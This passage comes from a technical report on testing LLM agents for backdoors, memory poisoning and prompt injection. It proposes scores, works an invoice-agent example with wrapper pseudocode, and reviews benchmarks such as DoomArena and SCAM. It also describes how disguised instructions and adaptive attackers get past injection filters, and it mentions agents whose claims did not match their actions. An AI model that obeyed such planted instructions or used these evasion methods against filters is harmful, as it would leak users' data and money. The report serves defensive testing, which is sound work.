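In an experiment added in the ACL version, Feng and colleagues varied the poisoning ratio, the share of the memory store that the attacker had poisoned. On the GPT models, memory attacks succeeded 53.06% of the time with a ratio of 0.1, 77.97% with 0.2 and 97.72% with 0.5. The figure in the abstract therefore assumes that the attacker controls a fifth of the store. An attacker who controlled a tenth would do worse than the average tool attack. Memory may still be the easiest part of an agent to attack, but whether these results support that depends on the poisoning ratio, so testers should report the ratio next to the score.

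### Scores for a backdoor test

A backdoor test has to establish whether the target action depends on the trigger, how precisely it does so, and whether the user would notice. The table lists scores for this purpose. Some are in common use, and others are new proposals in this report.

| Score | Definition | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Target-action rate with the trigger | Share of triggered runs in which the agent performs the target action (the attack success rate) | Common use |
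| Target-action rate without the trigger | The same share when the backdoor is in place but the trigger is absent | Common use |
| False activation rate | The same share on near-trigger controls | Proposed here |
| Covert success rate | Share of triggered runs in which the agent performs the target action and also completes the user's task | Proposed here |
| Persistence | Share of later steps or sessions that the attack still affects after the tester removes the item that carried the trigger | Proposed here |
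| Severity | How much harm each target action does, on a scale fixed before the test | Proposed here |

A near-trigger control is an input that resembles the trigger but should not activate the backdoor. If the trigger is a supplier's name, the control could be another supplier whose name differs by one word. If it is a date, the control could be the day before, and if it is a "connection refused" error, a different server error. The tester learns most by changing one feature of the trigger at a time and reporting each kind of control separately. A false activation rate of 15% averaged over four kinds of control could mean 15% on each, or 60% on one and zero on the rest.

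The tester needs a precise description of the trigger before choosing the controls. In the pretraining experiments by Hu and colleagues, the trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, so activations on unfamiliar paths containing that name were correct. A tester who defined the trigger as the exact paths in the poisoned documents would have counted those activations as false.

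### A worked example

Suppose a tester plants a backdoor in a copy of the invoice agent. The backdoor is designed to make the copy email the company's bank details to an outside address when a certain supplier's name appears. The tester runs the copy on 200 invoices in each of three conditions.

In the clean runs, where the backdoor is in place but the trigger is absent, the agent completes 160 tasks and performs 2 target actions. In the triggered runs, it completes 155 tasks and performs 150 target actions. In 130 of the triggered runs, it performs the target action and also pays the invoice correctly. In the near-trigger controls, which contain similar names, it performs 30 target actions.

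| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benign utility | 160 / 200 | 80% |
| Utility under attack | 155 / 200 | 77.5% |
| Target-action rate without the trigger | 2 / 200 | 1% |
| Target-action rate with the trigger | 150 / 200 | 75% |
| Increase caused by the trigger | 75% − 1% | 74 points |
| False activation rate | 30 / 200 | 15% |
| Covert success rate | 130 / 200 | 65% |
| Share of successful attacks that were covert | 130 / 150 | 86.7% |

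Utility falls by only 2.5 points, so an ordinary performance test would probably not raise concern. Yet in 65% of triggered runs, the supplier gets paid, the user sees a finished job and the bank details leave the company. From the attack success rate and utility under attack alone, a reader could only place the covert success rate between 52.5% and 75%. To get the exact figure, the tester has to record both outcomes for each run.

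False activations help the company because they would probably lead someone to discover the problem long before the attacker made much use of the backdoor. Suppose that of every 10,000 real invoices, one has the trigger and 100 have a similar name. At the rates in the table, the agent would leak the bank details about 0.75 times because of the trigger, 15 times because of similar names and 99 times on the other invoices. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs much lower rates on both similar names and other invoices, so a tester who wants to imitate a careful attacker should plant a more precise backdoor.

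The estimate of 99 leaks is very rough because it is based on only 2 runs out of 200. The agent might also have leaked the data in those 2 runs without the backdoor. The tester can check this by running a clean agent on the same invoices. This check matters most when the agent might take the target action anyway. In the WebShop experiments by Yang, Bi and colleagues, for example, the clean agent behaved as the attacker wanted 9% of the time.

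In 25 other triggered runs, the agent neither leaked the details nor completed the task. It may have crashed, refused to continue, or tried both jobs and failed. These cases all get the same scores, so the tester has to read the trajectories to tell them apart.

### Measuring persistence

The counts in the example don't measure persistence, because the trigger stayed in the context until the end of each run. To measure persistence within a run, the tester can delete the tool output containing the trigger as soon as the model has read it, then count the later steps that still serve the attacker. Such steps might follow a plan that the model wrote while the trigger was present.

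For attacks that last beyond a single run, the notation in *MemoryDojo* is helpful. Yang and colleagues write $M_t$ for the state of the memory after session $t$, and $\tau_t$ for the trajectory of that session. The harness updates the memory at the end of each session and searches it before the next:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1},\ \tau_t), \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1},\ x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the new task, $c_t$ is what the harness retrieves for it, and $U$ and $\rho$ stand for whatever methods of writing and retrieval the memory system uses. The attacker's text enters once, in session $t_0$. A function $\psi$ equals 1 if the agent's actions and reply in a session carry out the attacker's goal, and 0 if they don't. If the test has $T$ sessions, the persistence score proposed here is the average of $\psi$ over the sessions after $t_0$:

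$$P = \frac{1}{T-t_0}\sum_{t=t_0+1}^{T}\psi(\tau_t)$$

The tester deletes the hostile item at the end of session $t_0$ and computes $P$ from the later sessions. The result depends on what the tester deletes, because $U$ may extract facts from an email or merge them with older entries. Suppose a tester runs 20 sequences with five later sessions each, for a total of 100. If the tester deletes only the hostile email, the agent performs the target action in 50 of these sessions. If the tester also deletes the memory entry that came from the email, the agent performs it in 12. The remaining 12% suggests that the false information has spread to other entries, so a company that deleted only the obvious entry would still be at risk.

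These figures need a control with the same number of sessions and no attack. An agent's behaviour can get worse as its memory fills up, even if nobody has tampered with it. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) measured how often memory led agents to break rules across eight memory designs and three office-assistant scenarios. The risk grew with the length of the agent's history. Comparing session 20 of a poisoned sequence with session 1 of a clean one would therefore overestimate the effect of the poison.

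Counting each stage of a memory attack separately is also useful, because the false entry has to get into memory, come up in a later search and then change what the agent does. If 90% of attempts store the entry, 50% of stored entries are retrieved and 80% of retrieved entries change the agent's behavior, the whole attack succeeds 36% of the time. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes an attack in which hostile content leads an assistant to store a fabricated memory about its user, which the assistant can retrieve and use after the hostile content has left the context. The attack caused ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models to store such memories. Counting only stored entries would overstate the success of the complete attack whenever a later stage failed.

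### Attacks that activate late

A test of persistence has to run long enough to catch a delayed attack. One study of delay examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. It covered four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift, in which the agent's behaviour changes gradually. One of the researchers, an assistant professor at the University of Regina, describes the study in an article from The Conversation, republished by Stuff.

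Slow-drift and backdoor attacks could get past evaluations that judged each step by itself, because their effects appeared only in later interactions. An agent could also look more suspicious at one stage and less suspicious at the next before the attack took effect, so a tester who stopped because the agent seemed to be recovering could miss it.

*ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, covers a study that it says appeared in *IEEE Access*. The study is useful evidence that delayed attacks need longer tests, but the article gives no success rates or typical delays, so it doesn't settle how long those tests should be. The article also notes that simulated attacks can't show how common such attacks are in practice. It describes a separate test by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, on an agent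 built with Amazon Bedrock. Hidden instructions altered the agent's summaries of its sessions and so carried over into later ones, which shows that the mechanism works on at least one commercial platform.

The chance that a new session retrieves the poisoned entry can help the tester decide how many sessions to run. If that chance is 10%, five sessions will all miss the entry 59% of the time, and the tester would need 29 sessions for a 95% chance of retrieving it at least once. Including a session whose task closely matches the entry can reduce the number needed. But that session only shows what happens when the harness retrieves the entry, so the tester still needs ordinary sessions to estimate how often it would do so. Recording the first session in which the target action happens, as well as the total number of sessions in which it happens, helps distinguish an attack that works at once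 from one that takes effect later.

### Agents that resist and agents that fail

A low attack success rate can mean that an agent ignored the attacker's instructions or that it tried to follow them and failed. WASP, a benchmark for web agents, calls the second case "security by incompetence". It separates the two by measuring how often an agent starts to follow the attacker's instructions and how often it achieves the attacker's goal.

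Suppose two agents each face 200 attacks and complete the attacker's goal in 24 of them, an attack success rate of 12%. The first agent started to obey in 30 runs and finished in 80% of them, while the second started in 160 runs and finished in 15%. If a more capable model let the second agent finish 80% of what it started, its attack success rate would rise to 64%. The upgrade would make the agent much more dangerous, even though the new model was no more willing to obey an attacker than the old one.

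BackdoorAgent's scores don't show whether an attack failed because the model resisted it or because the model wasn't capable of carrying it out. On Agent Code, DeepSeek-R1 completed only 25% of ordinary tasks, and none of the seven attacks succeeded more than 20% of the time, so either explanation is possible. Its results on Agent Drive suggest that it wasn't good enough at programming to carry out the Agent Code attacks. On Agent Drive, BadChain succeeded against the same model in 93% of runs, and the attacker's goal could be as simple as a sudden stop. This is only a hint, however, because the two applications also differ in other ways.

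On Agent Web, GPT-4o mini completed 99% of ordinary tasks, and no attack succeeded more than 9% of the time. An agent that can buy the right item can presumably buy the wrong one, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain the low attack success rates. But the model may never have read the hostile text. Also on Agent Web, five attacks never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5, while BadChain succeeded 97% of the time. A tester should check the trajectories to confirm that those five attacks reached the model before concluding that it resisted them.

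When a backdoor attack fails, the agent may have been unable to carry out the target action. The tester can make this less likely by choosing an action that takes one simple tool call. For a longer attack, the tester can ask the unmodified agent to carry out the same steps openly, in a test environment where they do no harm. If it fails, that suggests the task is too hard, but the tester has to check the trajectory to confirm that the agent tried the task rather than refusing it.

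### Severity

The attack success rate gives every target action the same weight. In BackdoorAgent's averages, a wrong answer counts as much as a deleted database or a car that stops without warning. Two backdoors that each work 75% of the time get the same score but could have very different consequences.

A severity scale can be short. For the invoice agent, a tester might use level 1 for an attempt that a payment limit blocks, level 2 for a payment that the bank can recall, and level 3 for money or data that the company can't get back. Whether harm is reversible matters a great deal for agents because, as *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* points out, nobody can take back an email that an agent has sent, whereas software can filter a harmful sentence before anyone reads it.

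The tester should report the number of runs at each level instead of an average. Ten blocked attempts and ten stolen payments would average to level 2, even though none of the 20 runs was at that level. The tester must also set the levels before the test, because it is tempting to rate the successful attacks as minor once the results are known.

For a similar reason, ranking models by a single combined score would be a mistake. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis* compared the rankings of twelve models on four safety benchmarks, which covered direct misuse, prompt injection and goal misalignment. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). This suggests that a model's score on one kind of safety is a poor guide to its score on another, although four benchmarks are too few to rule out some agreement. The low figure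 doesn't mean that any of the benchmarks is faulty, since a model could resist prompt injection well and still help a malicious user.

### Final state, trajectory or model judge

The scorer has to determine whether each target action happened. It can inspect the state of the environment after the run, apply fixed rules to the trajectory, or have another language model judge the trajectory, and each method produces different errors.

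| Method | Suits | What it can miss | What it can wrongly count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | Payments, deleted files, changed settings | Blocked attempts, changes that the agent later reverses, and leaks that leave no trace in the environment | An honest mistake with the same result as the attack |
| Rules applied to the trajectory | Attempts, tool inputs and the order of calls | Hostile code inside a tool, or the same harm by a route that the rules don't list | Legitimate use of a tool that the attacker also needs |
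| Model judge | Biased advice, misleading summaries and other free text | Subtle harm, or harm that hostile text in the trajectory persuades the judge to ignore | Unusual but harmless behaviour |

For the invoice agent in the worked example, the final state would show whether a supplier received the money. It would show the leak only if the simulated environment kept a copy of every outgoing email. A rule applied to the trajectory could search each call to the email tool for the company's account number. That would catch most leaks, but not if the agent first encoded the number or put it in a web address. A judge might catch the encoded number, since it doesn't need an exact match.

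The errors of a model judge do the most damage when the target action is rare. Suppose a judge misses 10% of real target actions and also flags 5% of innocent runs. In the worked example, it would give these results on average:

| Condition | True target actions | Judge's count | True rate | Judge's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 of 200 | About 12 | 1% | 6% |
| Near-trigger | 30 of 200 | About 36 | 15% | 18% |
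| Triggered | 150 of 200 | About 138 | 75% | 69% |

The measured activation rate is only slightly wrong for the triggered runs but six times too high for the clean runs. A reader would conclude that the backdoor often activates without its trigger, when nearly all of those activations are errors by the judge. Testers would miss this problem if they measured the judge's accuracy only on a mixed set of runs. They need to check it separately for triggered and clean runs, using runs with known outcomes, including many in which the backdoor did not activate.

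The final state is best for scoring harm that changes the environment, while fixed rules applied to the trajectory are best for scoring attempts and data leaks. A model judge is worth using, despite its extra errors, when fixed rules can't recognise the target action, such as advice that favours one supplier. Scoring the same runs with two methods helps to find mistakes. For example, if the trajectory contains a transfer to the attacker but the final balance hasn't changed, either a safeguard stopped the payment or one of the scorers is wrong, and the tester should read that run before publishing a rate.

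## Adding a small benchmark without changing the model

A company can apply these scores to its own agent with a few hundred runs and some extra code. In most cases, this code wraps the model without changing it.

### Architecture, weights and software

A backbone model's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and the calculations they perform. Its weights are the numbers those calculations use, learned in training. The software around the model includes the harness, the memory store and the tools. Adding a layer changes the architecture, fine-tuning changes the weights, and editing the text a tool returns changes only the software.

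None of the attacks described so far needs a new architecture, and most agent tests need only the software around the model. A tester can add a poisoned memory entry or a malicious tool to a copy of the agent without access to the model's internals, so the same test works on a closed model that the company uses through a provider's API. The tester has to change the model's weights only when testing a backdoor in them.

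### How BackdoorAgent attaches its attacks

BackdoorAgent's scores needed correcting above, but researchers can copy the benchmark's software design even if they distrust its averages. Feng and colleagues divide an agent into planning, memory and tool components, then attack it by replacing one component and leaving the other two unchanged.

The replacement is a wrapper, which is code that calls the original component, may alter the result, and passes it on. One wrapper goes where the agent produces a plan, one where the harness retrieves memory, and one where a tool returns its output. Agents differ in how often they search memory or call tools, so each wrapper runs whenever its step occurs and does not assume a fixed order.

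Because only one component changes, a tester who sees the target action knows where the attack came in. But the design leaves out attacks that combine two compromised components, such as a false memory that makes the agent trust a malicious tool.

Each run has a single configuration that specifies the agent, the tasks and the attack. The harness runs the agent until it finishes or reaches a step limit, and saves the full trajectory and the agent's internal state at every step. It also records how it built the prompt, read the tool calls, searched the memory and inserted the results, because a replay with different settings may not reproduce a failure. For example, if the harness retrieved five memory entries when the attack worked but retrieves only three in the replay, the poisoned entry may not reach the model.

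A wrapper around memory retrieval can also make an attack look easier than it is. If the wrapper adds the false entry to the search results, the entry always reaches the agent, whereas a real attacker has to get it stored and then wait for a search that finds it. In the earlier example of a three-stage memory attack, a test with this wrapper would measure the 80% success rate of the last stage instead of the 36% rate of the whole attack. To measure the whole attack, the tester has to present the hostile content in an earlier session and let the memory system store and retrieve it.

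### A wrapper for the invoice agent

The pseudocode below adds a harmless test to the invoice agent. The trigger is the name of an invented supplier. The marker is a one-sentence request for the agent to call `log_reference`, a dummy tool that only writes one line to a file. Calling that tool is the target action.

```
wrap(component, place, config, log):
    return function(input):
        original = component(input)
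        shown = original
        if place is in config.active
           and config.trigger appears in input or original
           and log.marker_step is empty:
              shown = original + config.marker
              log.marker_step = current step
        log.record(place, input, original, shown)
        return shown

run_once(task, config):
    world, memory, log = fresh copies
    agent = build_agent(
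        plan   = wrap(make_plan,     "plan",   config, log),
        memory = wrap(search_memory, "memory", config, log),
        tools  = wrap(call_tool,     "tool",   config, log))
    agent.run(task, step_limit)
    save(config, log,
         delivered     = log.marker_step is not empty,
         target_action = log contains a call to log_reference,
         after_marker  = that call came after log.marker_step,
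         task_done     = check_task(world))
```

The wrapper logs the original output and the version the agent received, so a reader can confirm that the marker reached the agent. It inserts the marker only once per run. Otherwise, a tool the agent calls six times would give the attack six chances, while a plan the agent writes once would give it only one, and the two rates would not be comparable.

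The dummy tool must be available in every run, including those without a trigger, and the agent must choose it. ASB's forced insertion of attack tools shows what happens otherwise. The plan wrapper needs care because it writes the attacker's step into the plan. A high success rate in that condition means that the agent follows its plan even after someone has tampered with it, not that an attacker could get the agent to write such a plan.

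A harmless target action keeps the test safe but probably overstates the risk, because a model that would refuse to email the company's bank details to a stranger may still record a reference number. Once the wrapper works, the tester can replace the dummy tool with a simulated email to an outside address, as long as the environment can't send real email.

### Attacks that enter through the environment

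*DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) puts the extra code outside the agent. Many agent benchmarks share a standard interface whose two main functions are `reset()`, which starts a fresh run, and `step()`, which carries out the agent's action and returns what the agent observes next. DoomArena's "attack gateway" wraps both functions and can insert hostile content into the observation. The wrapped environment looks like the original to the agent.

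A short configuration specifies the attack, the part of the environment the attacker controls, and a "success filter" that checks whether the attacker achieved their goal. The attack code is separate from the environment, so a tester can use one attack in several benchmarks. The tester can also switch from a dishonest customer to a hostile product catalogue by changing a few lines.

The approach suits agents whose internals the tester cannot access, because it needs only their actions. For the same reason, it cannot alter an agent's plans or private memory, so testing those requires wrappers like BackdoorAgent's.

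The team built gateways for τ-Bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark, and for BrowserGym, which runs web tasks such as those in WebArena, and sketched one for OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The experiments used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old models, so the results are more useful for designing a test than for choosing a model. These are the attack success rates without a defence:

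| Attack | Tasks | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customer | Airline, 50 tasks | 29.3% | 2.7% |
| Hostile product catalogue | Retail, 115 tasks | 34.8% | 39.1% |
| Hidden text in a banner | Forum, 114 tasks | 80.7% | 60.5% |
| Hidden text in a banner | Online shop, 192 tasks | 35.4% | 40.6% |
| Hidden text in a pop-up | Forum, 114 tasks | 97.4% | 88.5% |
| Hidden text in a pop-up | Online shop, 192 tasks | 92.7% | 42.7% |

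The same banner worked on GPT-4o more than twice as often on the forum as in the shop, and which of the two models was safer depended on the site. A small suite should therefore cover the different jobs the agent does, because a rate measured on twenty versions of one job could be badly wrong for the others.

Boisvert and colleagues overreach when they present Claude's rise from 2.7% to 39.1% as the effect of switching attackers within the airline environment. The higher figure comes from the retail tasks, where the agent also used a different prompting strategy. The change of attacker may well explain most of the gap, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

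Their evidence that attacks reinforce each other is mixed too. Combining a dishonest customer with a hostile catalogue gave an attack success rate of 70.8% on GPT-4o, about double the rate for the catalogue alone. On Claude the combined rate was 39.5%, almost the same as for the catalogue alone. The combined figures also include only trials in which the conditions for both attacks arose, so they cover a different set of trials from the single-attack figures.

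DoomArena already reports the covert success rate proposed earlier, which it calls the "stealth rate". This is the share of tasks in which both the agent and the attacker succeed. With the hostile catalogue, it was 14.8% on GPT-4o and 18.0% on Claude. On the web tasks it was zero throughout, and undefended agents completed no tasks after a pop-up attack. A tester who wants to imitate a careful attacker would need a less disruptive attack than those pop-ups.

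The defences in these experiments stopped the task as soon as they detected an attack. With GPT-4o as the judge, the detailed results show that the hostile catalogue's attack success rate against the GPT-4o agent fell from 34.8% to 8.7%. (The paper's main table instead gives 2.0%, which is the figure for GPT-4o mini.) On the web tasks, the judge stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks when an attack was present, so anyone could have disabled it by buying a banner ad. The team also concluded that the safety classifier Llama Guard is ineffective, but this is less well supported. They had set it to flag only one of its 14 categories of unsafe content, code interpreter abuse, which doesn't describe most of these attacks well.

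DoomArena's existing attacks are not backdoors, but its attack code can base what it inserts on the history of the run. A tester could make the catalogue return ordinary entries until a certain product appears and a hostile entry after that. This would imitate a tool with a hidden trigger without changing the agent.

### Backdoors that need altered weights

Wrappers imitate poisoned memory and malicious tools well because those attacks consist of altered text or code outside the model. Wrappers cannot reproduce a backdoor that the model has learned, because an ordinary model that reads the trigger name will just pay the supplier.

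A wrapper could intercept the model's tool call and change the account number. This is a good test of later safeguards, such as a payment limit or a monitor that compares account numbers with past invoices. It doesn't measure how easily the model would learn the backdoor, how precisely it would recognise the trigger, or whether later training would remove the backdoor.

BadAgent shows how much an attack can change when another paper imitates it. The original experiments trained the backdoor into the model's weights, and attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time. BackdoorAgent's version succeeded in between 7% and 27% of runs. The two papers used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough. It is also unclear how far BackdoorAgent's version departed from the original. Feng and colleagues describe all seven of their attacks as changes to one component, but they report BadAgent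 only on open models, as one would expect if the attack still involved the weights.

Testing this kind of backdoor requires a test checkpoint, which is a copy of an open model with a known, harmless backdoor. The tester fine-tunes the copy to call the dummy tool when the trigger appears and behave normally otherwise. Fine-tuning changes the weights but not the architecture, so the copy runs in the same harness. Ordinary fine-tuning software is enough. *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of backdoors in language models, made its poisoned models with LLaMA-Factory, a general fine-tuning library.

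The tester should make a second copy as a control, fine-tuned on the same tasks but without the triggered examples. If the backdoored copy completes fewer tasks than the original model, comparing it with the control shows whether the backdoor or the fine-tuning caused the drop. One backdoored copy also tests only one strength of attack. The earlier experiments on poisoned training data showed that a few more samples can turn a backdoor that hardly ever works into one that nearly always does, so a weak result from one copy is little reassurance. The tester should label both copies clearly and store them away from the models in service, because even a harmless backdoor could confuse a colleague who deployed the copy by mistake.

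An outside tester can't do this with a closed model, since only the provider can change its weights. Where a provider sells fine-tuning, a customer might be able to plant a harmless behaviour in a private copy, if the provider's rules allow it. The result would apply to that copy and the customer's training data, but wouldn't show whether the provider's own model already contained a backdoor. The company could also put an open test checkpoint in its harness to see whether its safeguards catch the target action. This wouldn't show how the closed model behaves, since that model might learn or express a backdoor quite differently.

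### A suite of 500 runs

For the invoice agent, a tester might write 20 tasks and run each one five times in each of five conditions, which makes 500 runs. Within a task, only the supplier's name and the active wrapper change.

| Condition | Supplier | Active wrappers | Where the marker should appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ordinary name | All three | Nowhere |
| Near-trigger | Name similar to the trigger | All three | Nowhere |
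| Trigger in plan condition | Trigger name | Plan | In the plan |
| Trigger in memory condition | Trigger name | Memory | Among the retrieved entries |
| Trigger in tool condition | Trigger name | Tool | In a tool's output |

In this version, the near-trigger runs mostly test the wrapper's code. If the trigger is "Hill Plumbing", a simple text search will also match "Hill Plumbing Supplies" and insert the marker by mistake. The runs measure the agent if the tester instead puts a false note in the memory store, because a search for one supplier may retrieve a note about the other. With a test checkpoint, they measure how precisely the model learned the trigger.

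#### Tokens, cost and time

The number of model calls per run has the largest effect on cost, because the harness usually sends the whole context again with each call. Let $b$ be the number of tokens in the context at the start, $g$ the number that each step adds, and $n$ the number of calls. The total input for one run is

$$I = nb + g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Suppose the instructions, tool descriptions and request take up 3,000 tokens, each step adds 800, and a run needs eight calls. The input is then $8 \times 3{,}000 + 800 \times 28 = 46{,}400$ tokens per run. If the model writes 200 tokens per call, the output is 1,600.

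| | One run | 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 46,400 | 23.2 million |
| Output tokens | 1,600 | 0.8 million |
| Cost at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens | $0.11 | $54 |
| Time at 6 seconds per call | 48 seconds | 6 hours 40 minutes, or 40 minutes with ten runs at once |

The prices and times are invented, and a company should substitute its own. Longer tasks raise the bill quickly, since going from eight calls to 16 would roughly triple the input, to 144,000 tokens per run. Some providers charge less for context they have already processed, but a model that reasons at length before each call could multiply the output as well.

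Token use will differ between conditions. Feng and colleagues measured it over complete runs and found that attacks on memory added the most tokens as the trigger grew stronger, because the harness kept retrieving the hostile text and putting it back into the context. Attacks on planning added the fewest. A pilot of four tasks in all five conditions takes only 20 runs and gives a better estimate than the formula, since the logs contain the actual counts.

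Staff time will often cost more than the tokens. Reviewing 30 trajectories at five minutes each takes two and a half hours, but it is still worth doing because the logs often show mistakes that can't be seen in the totals.

Published results should include the cost and the variation between runs. For example, the *AgentHarm Benchmark* leaderboard, hosted at Princeton University, covers a test of harmful requests. It lists the total API cost next to each agent's score and, where there are several runs, gives the lowest and highest values.

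#### What to run, and when

The company does not need all 500 runs every time someone edits a prompt.

| Occasion | Test | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the prompt, the harness or a tool | Five tasks, once in each condition | 25 |
| A new backbone model or memory system, or a major release | The full suite | 500 |
| A new base checkpoint, new fine-tuning data or a new quantization format | Test checkpoint and control, each with clean, near-trigger and triggered tasks | 600 |

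At the prices above, the 25-run test would cost less than $3 and take about 20 minutes if the runs are done one at a time. It can reveal that something has broken. If the marker in a tool's output usually works 75% of the time, it has only about a 0.1% chance of failing in all five runs, so five failures probably mean that the marker no longer arrives or that the agent has changed a great deal. A fall from 75% to 50% would usually go unnoticed, since the expected number of successes would drop only from about four to two or three.

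#### What 500 runs can miss

Each condition has only 100 runs. An agent that performs the target action in 1% of near-trigger runs on average has a 37% chance of never doing so in 100 runs. Comparisons between locations are also coarse, because two success rates near 50% must differ by about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat five repeats of one task as five independent tests. If an agent does the same thing every time it sees a given task, the suite contains only 20 independent tests per condition. If the target action never occurred in those 20 tests, the upper bound on its true rate would be about 14%, compared with about 3% for 100 independent tests.

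The suite also has only one trigger and one session per run. It would miss an attack that activates only in a later session, and it provides no evidence about triggers such as a date or a long context.

### SCAM, a benchmark of 30 scenarios

A benchmark from the password manager company 1Password is an example of what a small team can do at this scale. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes the Security Comprehension and Awareness Measure (SCAM), which the company published in February 2026. It has 30 scenarios in which an agent does routine office work with a simulated inbox, web browser and password vault. The company tested eight unmodified models through their providers' ordinary APIs.

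SCAM mainly tests phishing, in which a fake message or website tricks its target into giving away a password or money. A few scenarios include prompt injection, but none involves a planted backdoor. Each model ran every scenario three times with no special guidance and three times with a "security skill", a document of about 1,200 words on how to recognise threats. That makes 180 runs per model and 1,440 in total.

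Thirty scenarios were enough to show large differences between models. Average safety scores without the skill ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Opus 4.6. Every model made at least one critical error in every run of the benchmark, such as typing a real password into a fake login page. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to forward meeting notes that contained passwords, and every model forwarded the notes every time without mentioning the passwords.

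Repeating the runs also showed that a single run would have been a fair measure of GPT-4.1 Mini but a less reliable one of Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4.1 Mini's score had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points across its three runs, because it kept failing the same scenarios. Claude Haiku 4.5's score had a standard deviation of 5.4 points, and it made 6 to 11 critical errors per run.

Another case shows why a log should record the order of events. Claude Opus 4.6 opened a fake login page, entered the user's password, and only then warned that the address looked like phishing. A scorer that searched the final reply for a warning would have passed this run.

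With the skill, every model scored between 95% and 99%, and critical errors across all models and runs fell from 287 to 10. (The article's introduction gives different totals, for six models instead of eight.) This is a large effect for one page of guidance, but 1Password wrote both the guidance and the test, and it has a commercial interest in agents handling passwords safely. Meller points out that the document mentions none of the scenarios, but some of its rules fit them closely. For example, he credits the advice to read content before sharing it with solving the meeting-notes scenario. The article also doesn't report how often the skill made agents refuse safe requests, and an agent that refused everything suspicious could score well while annoying its users.

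Outsiders can check these points. According to Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials*, 1Password released the scenarios, scoring and testing tools under the MIT licence, so others can reuse and change them. Its *SCAM* website also replays recorded runs, which used no real accounts or passwords. A company could add a trigger and its controls to some of these scenarios to make a small backdoor test, with much of the office environment already built.

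### Mistakes in the test itself

State leaking from one run into the next is a common fault in small suites, and its effects can look like findings about the agent. Suppose the agent saves the marker to its memory during a triggered run and the harness doesn't reset the store. In the next clean run, the agent may retrieve the marker and call the dummy tool, and the tester will conclude that the backdoor activates without its trigger. Files, browser cookies and sent emails can leak in the same way, especially when several runs share an environment. The tester can save a fingerprint of the memory and environment at the start of each run and reject any run whose fingerprint doesn't match the intended starting state. Running the conditions in random order doesn't stop leaks, but it keeps them from always favouring the same condition.

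A wrapper can also break the task. Many tools return structured data, and a sentence added in the wrong place can make the whole reply unreadable. The agent then fails the user's task for a reason unrelated to the attack, as happened in some AgentDojo tasks. Before the main test, the tester can run the 20 tasks once without wrappers and once with wrappers that pass everything through unchanged. If the agent completes 17 tasks without them and 9 with them, the wrapper almost certainly has a fault.

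Sometimes the marker never reaches the model, because the agent doesn't call the wrapped tool or the harness shortens the tool's output. The `delivered` field in the log records whether it arrived. If the marker arrives in 80 of 100 triggered runs and the agent performs the target action in 60 of those 80, the success rate is 60% over all triggered runs and 75% over the runs in which the marker arrived. Both figures are worth reporting, because the first describes the agent as a whole and the second describes how the model responds to the attack.

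Simulated users and automatic judges introduce problems of their own. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) reports on tests of data leakage in which language models played the users and scored the results. A review of the runs found simulated users that had swapped roles with the agent, judges that misinterpreted what had happened, and agents whose claims did not match their actions. There is good reason to start with a fixed request and a rule that checks for one tool call, because they avoid most of these problems.

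The reviewers also found agents that behaved as if they knew they were in a simulation. A marker alone can cause this. If the dummy tool has "test" in its name, or the marker is an odd string in the middle of an invoice, the agent may become more cautious or stop to ask a question, and the tester may mistake that for resistance to the attack. To check, the tester can replace the marker with a harmless sentence of the same length, such as a note about office opening hours. If the agent completes as many tasks with that sentence as without it, but fewer with the marker, then the marker's wording is affecting the agent even when it never calls the dummy tool.

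## Making the results trustworthy: stronger attackers, repeated runs and agents that exploit the test

The marker in the 500-run suite stays the same however the agent responds to it. A real attacker who fails will usually try something else, so a low attack success rate with one fixed text may only mean that the tester didn't try others. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack to get past the particular defence under test.

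*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train agents to resist prompt injection, points out that researchers call attackers "adaptive" in two senses. A defence-aware attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. An iterative attacker tries an attack, looks at what the agent did, then revises the attack and tries again. An attacker can be both, so testers should report whether theirs was defence-aware, iterative or both, and how many attempts they allowed.

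### Three rounds of attack on two filters

The output filter that stopped every standard attack on AgentDojo did less well when Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried to get past it. They used AgentDojo's Slack tasks, in which the agent works in a simulated office chat. They attacked in three stages, using each later stage only on the cases where the earlier ones had failed.

Stage 1 used one of AgentDojo's standard attacks. Stage 2 used seven templates that disguise the attacker's instruction as routine metadata, sometimes next to an obvious decoy for the filter to catch. In stage 3, a language model that knew how the defence worked rewrote the attack over ten rounds, using feedback from the defence and examples of earlier successes and failures.

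The team ran this procedure against their own filter, the Sanitizer, and against PromptArmor, a defence that uses a language model to find suspicious passages and then deletes them.

| Share of all cases in which the attack succeeded | PromptArmor | Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, standard attack | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Stage 2, disguised instructions | 64.0% | 12.5% |
| Stage 3, adaptive attacker | 3.5% | 17.5% |
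| Total | 75.5% | 30.0% |

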